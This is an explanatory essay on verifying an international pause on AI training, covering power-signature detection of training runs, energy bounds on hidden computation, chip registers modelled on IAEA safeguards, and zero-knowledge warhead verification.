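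The rhythm drifts because chips overheat, networks get congested and one slow component delays all the others. A test for a fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from submarine sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The method divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then finds the path from piece to piece with the highest total strength, with a penalty for every jump in frequency. A slowly drifting rhythm produces a strong path, which random noise usually doesn't.

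The method was tested on simulated data centres. The main workload was training in half the cases and inference in the other half. Every case also had a few small training runs in the background. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the method caught at least 96% of the training runs in five minutes, however much the rhythm drifted. The better of two fixed-frequency tests caught 98% with no drift, but only 23% with moderate drift.

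The study also simulated eight ways to disguise a training run, and seven of them hid little. For example, the method still caught every run when training was mixed with other work and accounted for only a fifth of the power. The eighth disguise makes the training steps very irregular, and its strongest version hid 73% of five-minute recordings.

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, though, so the verifier can combine many recordings, even if each carries only weak evidence. Kimpson and colleagues combined the results over a full day and allowed a false alarm on only about one in a thousand honest days. They caught 87% of the runs that used the strongest disguise. Almost all of the remaining 13% would have escaped this test however long it ran, because their recordings hardly differed from those of inference.

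The irregular steps also make training less efficient. In tests with a small language model, the strongest disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after careful tuning. That would be a serious burden for a company. A government that badly wants a secret model might well accept it, but the run would take longer or need more chips, and both increase the risk of discovery by other means. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for large models.

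These results include no measurements from a real data centre, which is their biggest weakness. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training on published measurements, but they had to construct the inference from what is known about how chatbot servers schedule their work. They made it noisy so that the test wouldn't be too easy. If real inference sometimes has a steady rhythm, there will be more false alarms than the simulations suggest. They name two likely cases: servers that only read prompts and are under constant demand, and inference on large batches of stored text.

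Data centres may also install batteries or other equipment to smooth their power draw for the sake of the grid, which would hide the rhythm from an outside meter. The verifier would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips. The study covers only training in which all the chips run in step.

Despite these gaps, power sensors have a practical advantage over most alternatives. Baker and colleagues count external sensors among six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement, and note that verifiers could add them to existing data centres without replacing any chips. Someone still has to develop suitable sensors, protect the servers against tampering and learn to predict the sensor readings a given workload should produce.

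### How much computation a power meter can miss

Under a ban on all training, the verifier only has to recognise training. If a pause allows small runs, the verifier also has to know how much computation took place. Every operation takes energy, so a data centre's total energy use should give an upper limit on how many operations it performed. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how tight this limit is when the operator wants to cheat.

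The limit is loose because the energy per operation varies widely. On an A100, it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. The same meter reading could therefore come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter cannot exclude, as a share of what the chips could have done at full speed. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really took place. The total energy E then has three parts:

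E = r_dec·C_dec + r_cov·C_cov + E₀

C_dec is the number of declared operations, C_cov is the number of covert ones, and r_dec and r_cov are the average energy per operation of each kind. E₀ is the overhead, such as the energy a chip uses when idle.

The verifier knows only that r_dec lies somewhere between r_lo and r_hi, and that E₀ lies in a range of width ΔE₀. Honest work might have cost r_hi per operation with the overhead at its maximum, so the verifier can't object to any total up to that level. A cheater has the most room if the declared work actually cost only r_lo and the overhead was at its minimum. The energy left over for hidden work is then (r_hi − r_lo)·C_dec + ΔE₀. Dividing this by r_cov, now set to the lowest energy that a hidden operation could take, gives the largest possible number of hidden operations:

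C_cov = [(r_hi − r_lo)·C_dec + ΔE₀] / r_cov

Let C_max be the number of operations that the chips could have done at full speed in the declared number format, and let h = C_dec/C_max be the share that the declared work takes up. Dividing by C_max gives the bound from energy alone:

β = h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov·C_max)

Hidden work also has to fit into the share of time that the declared work leaves free, which is 1 − h. An A100 can run up to twice as fast in a simpler number format, so β can't exceed 2(1 − h). The true limit on β is the smaller of this time limit and the energy limit. As h rises, the declared work uses more energy, which can mask more hidden work, but it leaves less time for that work. The worst case, where the most work can be hidden, is therefore at an intermediate value of h.

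For declared work in a 16-bit format, Kimpson and colleagues measured r_hi = 2.19, r_lo = 1.10 and r_cov = 0.51 trillionths of a joule, and the overhead term is about 0.26. At h = 0.42, the energy bound is 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16, and the time bound is also 2 × (1 − 0.42) = 1.16. So in the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' capacity in the declared format.

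Nobody has shown that a cheater could achieve this. It would require combining the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work, and the hidden operations that used the least energy in the study were multiplications by zero, which are useless for training. But total energy alone is still a poor check, because Kimpson and colleagues produced pairs of runs on a real chip that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work worth up to 41% of capacity.

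Verification gets better as the verifier learns more. To show what the percentages mean, the table applies them to an illustrative data centre with 100,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together, the chips could do 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations a day at full speed. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Hidden operations per day | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
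|---|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 hours |
| Energy cost of the declared work | 0.34 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 8 hours |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as AI computation that the study measured | 0.071 | 6.1 × 10²³ | 39 hours |
| Chips were in use throughout, so overhead varied less | 0.059 | 5.1 × 10²³ | 47 hours |

Even under the strictest conditions, 5.9% of capacity is about 5 × 10²³ operations a day, enough for a violator to exceed Scher and colleagues' limit in two days. The meter would be much more useful with a higher limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations, and reaching that total at the same rate would take more than five years.

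The strictest conditions are also hard to meet. To learn what the declared work requires, the verifier would re-run it on trusted chips, but the result is reliable only if the verifier knows the original chips' clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for this is ready for use, and that without one β stays at about 1. The third condition is an assumption about the violator, which no instrument can check.

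The paper also covers the case where hidden training has to use the same 16-bit format as the declared work, which would lower the worst-case figure from 1.16 to 0.66. The 16-bit assumption may be out of date, since Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

All these figures come from A100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, and may not hold for the faster chips in the example. Kimpson and colleagues took the energy readings from the chips themselves. An outside meter would also measure the energy used for cooling and lost in the power supply, which would make β larger. They also have no formula for many chips together, because the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among them. Multiplying by 100,000 therefore gives only a sense of scale.

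### How far the comparison with nuclear tests holds

Nuclear tests and AI training both have signatures that are hard to avoid. A state can't test a bomb without releasing energy, and a developer can't train a model without updating its weights many times. Hiding either signature is possible but difficult, and large tests and large training runs are the easiest to detect.

The most obvious difference from seismic monitoring is access. Seismic waves cross borders, so a station in Kazakhstan could record the 2020 event at Lop Nur, in China. The power fluctuations from AI training travel along cables that belong to the operator and the local grid, so a foreign verifier can record them only if the inspected party allows a meter on site and doesn't tamper with it. Refusing the meter would be suspicious, but it wouldn't show that anyone was training.

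Inference, which is permitted, is also much more similar to training than earthquakes are to explosions. Earthquakes move the rock differently, but inference shares the forward pass with training, on the same chips and often with the same model. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training workloads on an H100, nearly all of them inference. In 35% of them, the ratio of calculation to memory traffic was within the range for training, so the ratio alone could not rule out training. They could still distinguish most inference from training by how the readings changed over time.

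Some training also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and receives a score for each before updating its weights. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Rahman and Tajdari list reinforcement learning among their workloads.

The operator of a data centre also chooses the permitted work, and can run the kind of inference that looks most like training all day. A state trying to hide a nuclear test has fewer options, because it can't schedule an earthquake, and although it can schedule mining blasts, even a large mine can't produce them continuously. If the inference raises a lot of false alarms, the verifier will have to either investigate them all or raise the alarm threshold and miss more violations.

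Test-ban monitors can settle some doubtful cases by detecting radioactive xenon, which no earthquake or chemical explosion produces. The nearest equivalent in AI training is the weight update, which inference lacks. But Gargiulo and Kulp detected it with a fast probe next to the chip, and a meter that takes a few readings a second for a whole building is too slow to do so. The verifier can use one meter and accept more ambiguity, or ask for sensors on thousands of chips, which the inspected party is less likely to allow.

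Seismologists have had far more practice, because many past nuclear tests gave them recordings of known explosions. For AI training, researchers have a few thousand recordings from machines with at most eight chips, and simulations of larger machines. The obvious next step is to meter large data centres whose owners disclose what they are running, and check how often the methods correctly identify it. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips but don't yet have the equipment, and companies don't share the power data from their data centres.

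## Declared inventories and the search for what was not declared

A power meter is only useful in a data centre that the verifier knows about. Satellites can find the largest data centres, but not a few hundred chips in an ordinary building, or any number of chips boxed up in a warehouse. The verifier therefore needs a list of all the chips in a country, and good reason to believe that the list is complete.

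Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem with uranium and plutonium since the 1960s. They are good at checking the material that states declare, but the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear program in 1991 showed that this isn't enough. The changes that followed are the closest precedent for a complete register of AI chips.

### Nuclear material as a set of accounts

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, lets all its members use nuclear energy but forbids all except five of them to have nuclear weapons. Members without that right must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept its inspections, under a system called safeguards. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), inspectors rely mainly on comparing each declaration with their own measurements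 and samples, and on using seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

The accounts work much like those of a shop. The operator of a plant records what comes in and goes out, and from time to time measures what is actually there. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF, which the European Nuclear Society's *Material unaccounted for* defines as the gap between the real inventory and the books:

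MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. According to its records, 600 kg should be left, but inspectors measure 597 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Plutonium passes through such a plant as powders and liquids, which can't be measured perfectly. If each of the four figures has an independent error of about 0.5%, the typical error in the MUF is about 14 kg. A gap of 3 kg is therefore no evidence of theft. But someone could also have stolen 3 kg undetected by the accounts, and a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb.

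Seals and cameras reduce this problem. If the seal on a container is intact, nobody has opened the container since the last visit, so inspectors don't need to measure its contents again. In 2025 the IAEA checked more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 on-site verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

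Even a correct declaration soon becomes unreliable when inspectors lose access. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the US and Israeli attacks. In January 2026, the agency warned Iran that without declarations and access, it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026). By June, Iran had still not told the agency how much of the uranium had survived or where it was (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). The inspectors' first task on returning would be to check whether their seals were intact and whether anything was missing.

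### What Iraq left out

Until 1991, inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted these inspections while it ran a secret weapons programme, which outsiders discovered only after the Gulf War. The inspectors could have accounted for every declared gram and still missed the programme, because Iraq had not declared it. They were checking whether declarations were correct and had few means of checking whether they were complete.

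Baker found that this older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. In each case, the programme came to light or was given up before the state had a weapon, though Iraq came close to having one.

The IAEA's governing board responded in 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to sign. States that sign must report on much more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit more places, including some buildings that contain no nuclear material but stand next to a nuclear plant. Inspectors also get visas for repeated visits, which removes one way for a state to delay them. The agency can combine inspectors' findings with satellite images and tips from national intelligence services.

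In 2023, Baker counted no known major failures of safeguards with an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging, but few attempts at serious violations were known, and a successful secret programme might still be undiscovered.

### How the IAEA concludes that nothing is hidden

If the IAEA is satisfied that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity, it draws what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use. According to Rasheed's *UAE secures IAEA's highest nuclear safeguards assurance for fourth year*, the agency considers the United Arab Emirates' reports under both agreements, along with its own inspections and independent analysis. It can draw the conclusion if the declared material is where it should be and nothing indicates undeclared material or activities.

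The agency bases this conclusion on the absence of warning signs. The Additional Protocol makes the agency more likely to notice such signs if they exist. Without an Additional Protocol, the agency's conclusion covers only declared material.

In its report on 2024, the IAEA counted 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Twenty-seven years after its board approved the protocol, the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 of these states and was still evaluating whether another 61 had undeclared material.

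Neither the United States nor China was among the 75. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they have voluntary agreements that cover only selected facilities, and the IAEA draws conclusions only about the material in those facilities. The two countries have never had to convince the agency that they had declared all their nuclear material. A pause in AI training would require them to convince inspectors that they had declared all their chips.

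### Reconstructing South Africa's production

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, after years of producing highly enriched uranium. The IAEA then had to find out whether South Africa had declared all the uranium it had enriched. A register of AI chips would start with the same difficulty, because millions of chips already exist.

*在南非的核查* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), the Chinese edition of an article in the IAEA's bulletin, describes how verification began in South Africa. A team of senior inspectors arrived in November 1991 and spent months checking the declared material against operating and accounting records. In March 1993, President de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built nuclear devices and then destroyed them. The agency added weapons experts to the team and widened the team's task to include the former weapons programme.

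South Africa had melted the uranium from its bombs into ingots and put them in a safe. The inspectors could weigh the ingots easily enough, but this didn't tell them how much uranium there should have been. The obvious method is to calculate it from what went into the enrichment plant. Enrichment splits uranium into a product with more of the isotope uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. None of the isotope disappears, so

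P = F(x_f − x_t)/(x_p − x_t)

where P is the amount of product, F is the amount of uranium fed into the plant, and x_f, x_p and x_t are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails.

The answer depends heavily on the tails. A plant that starts with 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and enriches its product to 90% makes 458 kg if the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235, but only 347 kg if they contain 0.4%. An inspector who couldn't tell these cases apart could overlook about 110 kg, enough for more than one bomb.

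In South Africa, almost all the material had ended up in the tails, which the operators considered worthless and hauled away. As a result, inspectors could not calculate a uranium-235 balance, according to *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, part of a training series from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). They instead used detailed records of how the plant had run over 15 years to estimate how much it could reasonably have produced. South Africa had kept these records against its own rules, and PNNL credits them alone with making it possible to assess whether the declaration was complete.

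South Africa also let the team visit every facility and location it asked to see, including closed ones, and compiled a history of its production, imports and transfers. Its first offer had been more limited, and the IAEA reported in 1992 that the team welcomed the enrichment plant's records but did not consider them sufficient. Heinonen (2014) notes in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the agency was still checking whether the figures for low-enriched uranium were complete even after it had reached its finding on the weapons programme.

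Inspectors can reconstruct a past programme, as they did in South Africa, but that case was unusually favourable because the country had already given up its weapons and wanted others to believe it. A state that wanted to hide part of its stock could destroy its records or change them before handing them over.

For AI chips, the useful records would be factory output, sales, deliveries and electricity bills. Companies in other countries hold many of these records, which makes it harder for one government to falsify them. But companies may not keep them for 15 years unless asked. Baker recommends setting up an incomplete verification system early and closing its gaps later. Requiring firms to keep records of chip sales would be an inexpensive way to start.

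### A register of AI chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted the most detailed rules for such a register. MIRI wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. Their 2025 draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP.

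The draft would require states to put every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Each country would have 120 days to find all groups above the limit, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that nobody could write off good chips as scrap and keep them.

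Owners would keep their chips and could go on using them for permitted work. Large data centres could stay where they are, while smaller groups of chips would move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. If the verifier couldn't establish what some chips were doing, those chips would have to be switched off, and inspectors would check continuously that they stayed off. A shutdown is much easier to verify than permitted use, but it also prevents anyone from using the chips for other work. A data centre that is switched off draws almost no power and gives off almost no heat, and a seal on its power supply would show whether anybody had reconnected it.

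New chips are the easiest to register because so few companies can supply them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print them. Three firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and Scher and colleagues propose halting production at any factory where inspectors can't do this.

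A factory could still hide chips by reporting good ones as defective, since every silicon wafer has some defective chips. If it made a million good chips and reported 1% of them as defective, it would have 10,000 to sell in secret. Memory sales would provide a cross-check, because a factory that bought memory for a million chips but declared 990,000 would have to explain the difference. China is the main exception to this narrow supply chain. Scher and colleagues note that it is developing its own, so foreign suppliers' records will become less useful for checking its declarations.

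Inspectors wouldn't have to count every chip in a data centre. If a share q of the declared chips is missing or fake, and the inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one problem is approximately

d = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips but has replaced 1,000 of them with dummies and moved the real ones elsewhere. Because 1% of the chips are dummies, examining 300 at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 100 have been replaced, they need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. This is quite practical, provided inspectors can tell a real chip from a dummy and the operator can't predict which ones they will choose. But the sample is drawn from the register, so it can only show whether the declared chips are there and can't reveal chips that were never declared.

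In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and sort their measures by purpose. Some keep monitored chips from breaking the rules, some bring newly made chips under monitoring, and the rest find existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the first two tasks to remain manageable even if an agreement covers quite small groups of chips, because governments have a drastic but reliable fallback for each. They can switch off the monitored chips or halt production at the few factories that matter. They have no such fallback for hidden chips, because they cannot switch off a data centre without knowing where it is.

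Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls. They acknowledge that their threshold of about 10,000 H100s for spotting data centres from space rests on a single analysis, in which software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and uses cooling units like those on 43% of commercial buildings in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a verifier can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively hides its chips.

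### What a 1% error leaves out

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. An inventory that accounted for 99% of them would still miss 202,000 chips.

The table shows what the missing chips could do if they all worked together. The calculation is based on Scher and colleagues' assumptions that each chip is as fast as an H100 and runs at half its peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

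| Share of world stock missing | Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 202,000 | 1.4 hours | 58 days |
| 0.1% | 20,200 | 14 hours | 1.6 years |
| 0.01% | 2,020 | 6 days | 16 years |
| 0.001% | 202 | 58 days | 158 years |

How accurate an inventory must be depends on the limit. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the verifier could miss about 32,000 chips and still be sure that a secret run would take at least a year to reach it. That is 0.16% of the world's stock, which is demanding but perhaps possible. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, the verifier could miss only 32 chips. No inventory of 20 million objects is that accurate, so an inventory alone can't enforce their limit. They would also rely on intelligence services, whistleblowers and restrictions on research.

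The missing chips would not all belong to one violator. If they were spread over thousands of owners who had forgotten to report them, they would pose little danger. A verifier should worry more about a small error in one country, where the government could collect the chips, than about a larger error spread over the world.

Today's figures are well below 99%. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unexplained. A verifier could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. But Epoch AI works from public information, while governments could demand sales records from every manufacturer and distributor.

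### Where undeclared chips could come from

Smuggling is the most obvious source of undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably been smuggled into China despite American export controls. That range spans 900,000 chips, almost as many as Epoch AI's total for China, which may already include some of the smuggled chips. These estimates are much too rough for American inspectors to tell whether a Chinese declaration was complete.

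The Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips are. Their owners have good reason not to report them, so an honest government could submit an incomplete register. Scher and colleagues suggest paying people to hand chips in, monitoring repair shops and having police pose as buyers. These methods should work reasonably well against private owners, but they depend on a government that wants to find the chips. If the government itself is hiding them, foreign inspectors have to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and sales records from abroad.

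Chips made before registration began are a larger group, and most of them are legal. Scher and colleagues rightly argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total, in reply to people who think the older chips will hardly matter because new production will soon exceed the existing stock. A hidden group of 20,000 chips can do the same amount of training whether the world has 20 million chips or 200 million. Their plan starts with the largest sites. Authorities would begin monitoring all groups of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest groups would take until the second year. Most chips are in large data centres, so this would cover most of the stock quickly, but it would also give a government time to break up a large group and hide the parts.

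Consumer processors, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers, would be harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. The MIRI draft limits total computing capacity rather than a particular type of chip, so it would cover consumer cards if someone collected enough of them in one place, but it doesn't require a register of individual cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try. Leaving consumer cards out is reasonable as long as a forbidden training run needs far more computing power than a violator could secretly assemble from them.

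A violator could also spread the training over many small sites. On the same assumptions as in the table, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days needs about 390 H100s. At the limit of 16 chips per site, that means 25 sites and about $12.5 million worth of chips. If slow connections between the sites halved the speed, the run would need about 50 sites. The draft forbids linking small groups of chips in this way, but the verifier would have to notice the link, and none of the sites would be on the register. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would need more than 24,000 such sites, which would be very hard to keep secret.

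### How chips compare with uranium

Chips are much easier to count than nuclear material. Inspectors have to measure the plutonium in a processing plant, and there is always some error. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so a well-run data centre should be able to account for every one, and measurement error can't explain any that are missing.

Chip manufacturing is also more concentrated. Many countries mine uranium, but a state that wanted to make advanced AI chips in secret would need machines from ASML and a factory that is very difficult to build and run. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret production of frontier chips infeasible today. AI chips also typically last only a few years, whereas a hidden stock of highly enriched uranium will still be usable in a bomb in a hundred years. If the verifier can stop new chips from being diverted, the undeclared stock will shrink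 on its own, although better algorithms may make the remaining chips more useful.

Finding undeclared chips is harder. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. Handling them also leaves microscopic traces that inspectors can find in dust after the material is gone. A chip that is switched off emits nothing, and it leaves no residue in a building after it is removed. Inspectors who arrive at an empty hall may find heavy power cables and cooling pipes, but they could not tell from these how many chips there had been or where they went.

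Starting late makes this problem worse. International safeguards began when few countries had much nuclear material, and they expanded along with the industry. A chip register would begin with more than 20 million chips already in use around the world, some of them held by smugglers. In South Africa, inspectors had to reconstruct the past output of the country's enrichment plants, and the government helped them. For chips, inspectors would have to do similar work in every major country at once, and some governments might not want them to succeed.

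Most uses of uranium are permitted, as are most uses of chips. But the uranium in most power stations can't be used in a bomb unless somebody enriches it much further, and extracting plutonium from used fuel takes a special plant. Inspectors can concentrate on these steps, which take time and large facilities. AI chips have no equivalent step, because an operator can switch them from inference to forbidden training by changing only the software. Even with a complete and correct register, the verifier would therefore know only which chips to monitor, and would still have to find out what each had computed.

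## Confirming a warhead without learning its design

To find out what a chip has computed, a verifier needs some access to models and data that their owner wants to keep secret. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with warheads. Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly avoided it by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count without examining the warheads. If a treaty also covered warheads in storage, inspectors would have to confirm that every object sent for dismantlement was a real warhead, because a state could otherwise hand over a fake and keep the weapon. But they must not learn how the warhead is built, since this could help another country make one or find its weaknesses.

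*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) describes two kinds of fake warhead. An isotopic hoax has the right shape but uses cheaper material, such as plutonium from an ordinary reactor. A geometric hoax contains the right materials in a useless shape, such as rough slabs instead of precisely made shells.

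### Attributes and templates

One way to catch fakes is to agree on a list of attributes that any real warhead should have. A Russian weapons laboratory, with American support, built a device that checked three: whether an object contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether it had less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239. The laboratory demonstrated the device to Russian and American experts in 2009, according to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*.

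With a list, the inspected party, usually called the host, knows exactly which fakes will pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston make this objection in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. If a warhead contained 4 kg of plutonium, the host could remove almost half of it and still meet the 2 kg threshold. A higher threshold would prevent this, but it would also reveal more to the inspectors about how much plutonium a real warhead contains.

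The alternative is to compare each object with a template, a measurement of a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system that uses only 16 numbers, taken from the gamma rays an object gives off. The Pantex plant in Texas has used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium pits, the hollow cores of warheads. Templates are generally considered harder to cheat than attributes, and they work best when a treaty covers many warheads of the same type.

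With either method, the instrument measures something secret, so designers have added an information barrier, which processes the measurement and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host has to be sure the device doesn't leak the measurement, and the inspector has to be sure the green light is genuine. In most plans the host supplies the device, so a hidden switch could turn the light green for a fake warhead. The inspector can't take the device apart afterwards to check for one, because it has handled secret data. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) suspect that nobody will manage to build a device that both sides fully trust.

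### A measurement that reveals nothing

In 2012 Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested a way to compare warheads without recording their secret design information. They adapted the zero-knowledge protocol, a cryptographic method for proving to a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, picking a secret number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches, so he has good reason to trust the tenth. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out what it was because he doesn't know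 how many marbles were already in the buckets.

For warheads, the marbles become bubbles. A bubble detector is a tube of gel full of tiny liquid droplets, and when a fast neutron hits a droplet, it can turn into a visible bubble that stays in the gel. The detector needs no electronics, and it keeps adding up bubbles over several exposures. The version of the protocol in Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, works roughly as follows:

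1. The two sides select a reference warhead and put it, along with the warheads due for dismantlement, in sealed containers.
2. They agree on a total, N_max, which is the number of bubbles a detector would collect with nothing in front of it.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions to measure.
4. The host, who knows the design, calculates how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position. In private, the host exposes the detectors to enough neutrons to supply the rest of N_max in advance. This is the preload. The host prepares one set of detectors for the reference and an identical set for the object under test, and covers them so that the inspector can't see the bubbles.
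5. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which object.
6. Both objects receive the same dose of neutrons, and the two sides count the bubbles.

Let R be the count that a genuine warhead produces at some position, and X the count that the actual object produces there. The preload is N_max − R, so the final total is

T = N_max − R + X

If the object is genuine, X equals R and the total is N_max at every position. Otherwise, the total differs from N_max by X − R. The table gives an invented example with four detectors and N_max = 1,000, and leaves out random noise.

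| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 | Detector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead alone (secret) | 620 | 340 | 410 | 700 |
| Honest preload (secret) | 380 | 660 | 590 | 300 |
| **Total: genuine warhead, honest preload** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fake alone | 620 | 450 | 520 | 700 |
| **Total: fake, honest preload** | 1,000 | 1,110 | 1,110 | 1,000 |
| Preload made to suit the fake | 380 | 550 | 480 | 300 |
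| **Total: genuine warhead, fake's preload** | 1,000 | 890 | 890 | 1,000 |

The fake lets too many neutrons through in the middle, which might happen if the host had replaced a dense metal with a lighter one. Counts of around 1,000 vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 32, so an excess of 110 at two detectors is easy to notice. By a standard statistical test, a genuine warhead would produce totals this far from 1,000 less than once in 10,000 measurements.

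An inspector who sees four totals of about 1,000 learns nothing about the design, because both sides agreed on that number in advance and a genuine warhead of any design would produce it. The random variation in the totals must not reveal the design either. If the host preloaded detector 2 with exactly 660 bubbles each time, only the other 340 would vary, with a standard deviation of about 18. With a fixed preload at detector 4, the standard deviation would be about 26. After enough repetitions, the inspector could work out the secret counts from these differences. The preload therefore has to vary randomly in the same way as a real neutron count. The total then has a standard deviation of about 32 at every position, whatever the warhead's design, so the inspector could have generated similar numbers on a computer without inspecting the warhead.

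### Why the inspector chooses at random

A dishonest host could prepare a preload that suits the fake, so that the fake also reaches 1,000 everywhere. But the host has to prepare the detectors before knowing where they will go. If both sets suit the fake, the reference warhead will fail. If both are honest, the fake will fail. The best option is to prepare one of each and hope that the inspector matches them correctly, which happens half the time. If the two sides repeat the procedure k times with new detectors, the host gets away with it every time with probability 2^−k, so the chance of being caught is

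1 − 2^−k

The chance of catching a cheating host is 50% after one round, 97% after five and 99.9% after ten. These figures assume that the measurement always reveals a mismatch. The inspector can do better by choosing separately for each pair of detectors. In the example, the two preloads differ at detectors 2 and 3, so the host would have to be lucky twice and would escape detection in a single round only a quarter of the time.

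The host might also choose preloads halfway between the honest ones and those that suit the fake. Detectors 2 and 3 would then be off by only 55, whichever set the inspector chose. That is less than two standard deviations, so the inspector could easily miss it in a single round. But the error is the same every time, while the noise partly cancels out. Over ten rounds, each of these detectors would be off by 550 in total, more than five times the standard deviation of about 100.

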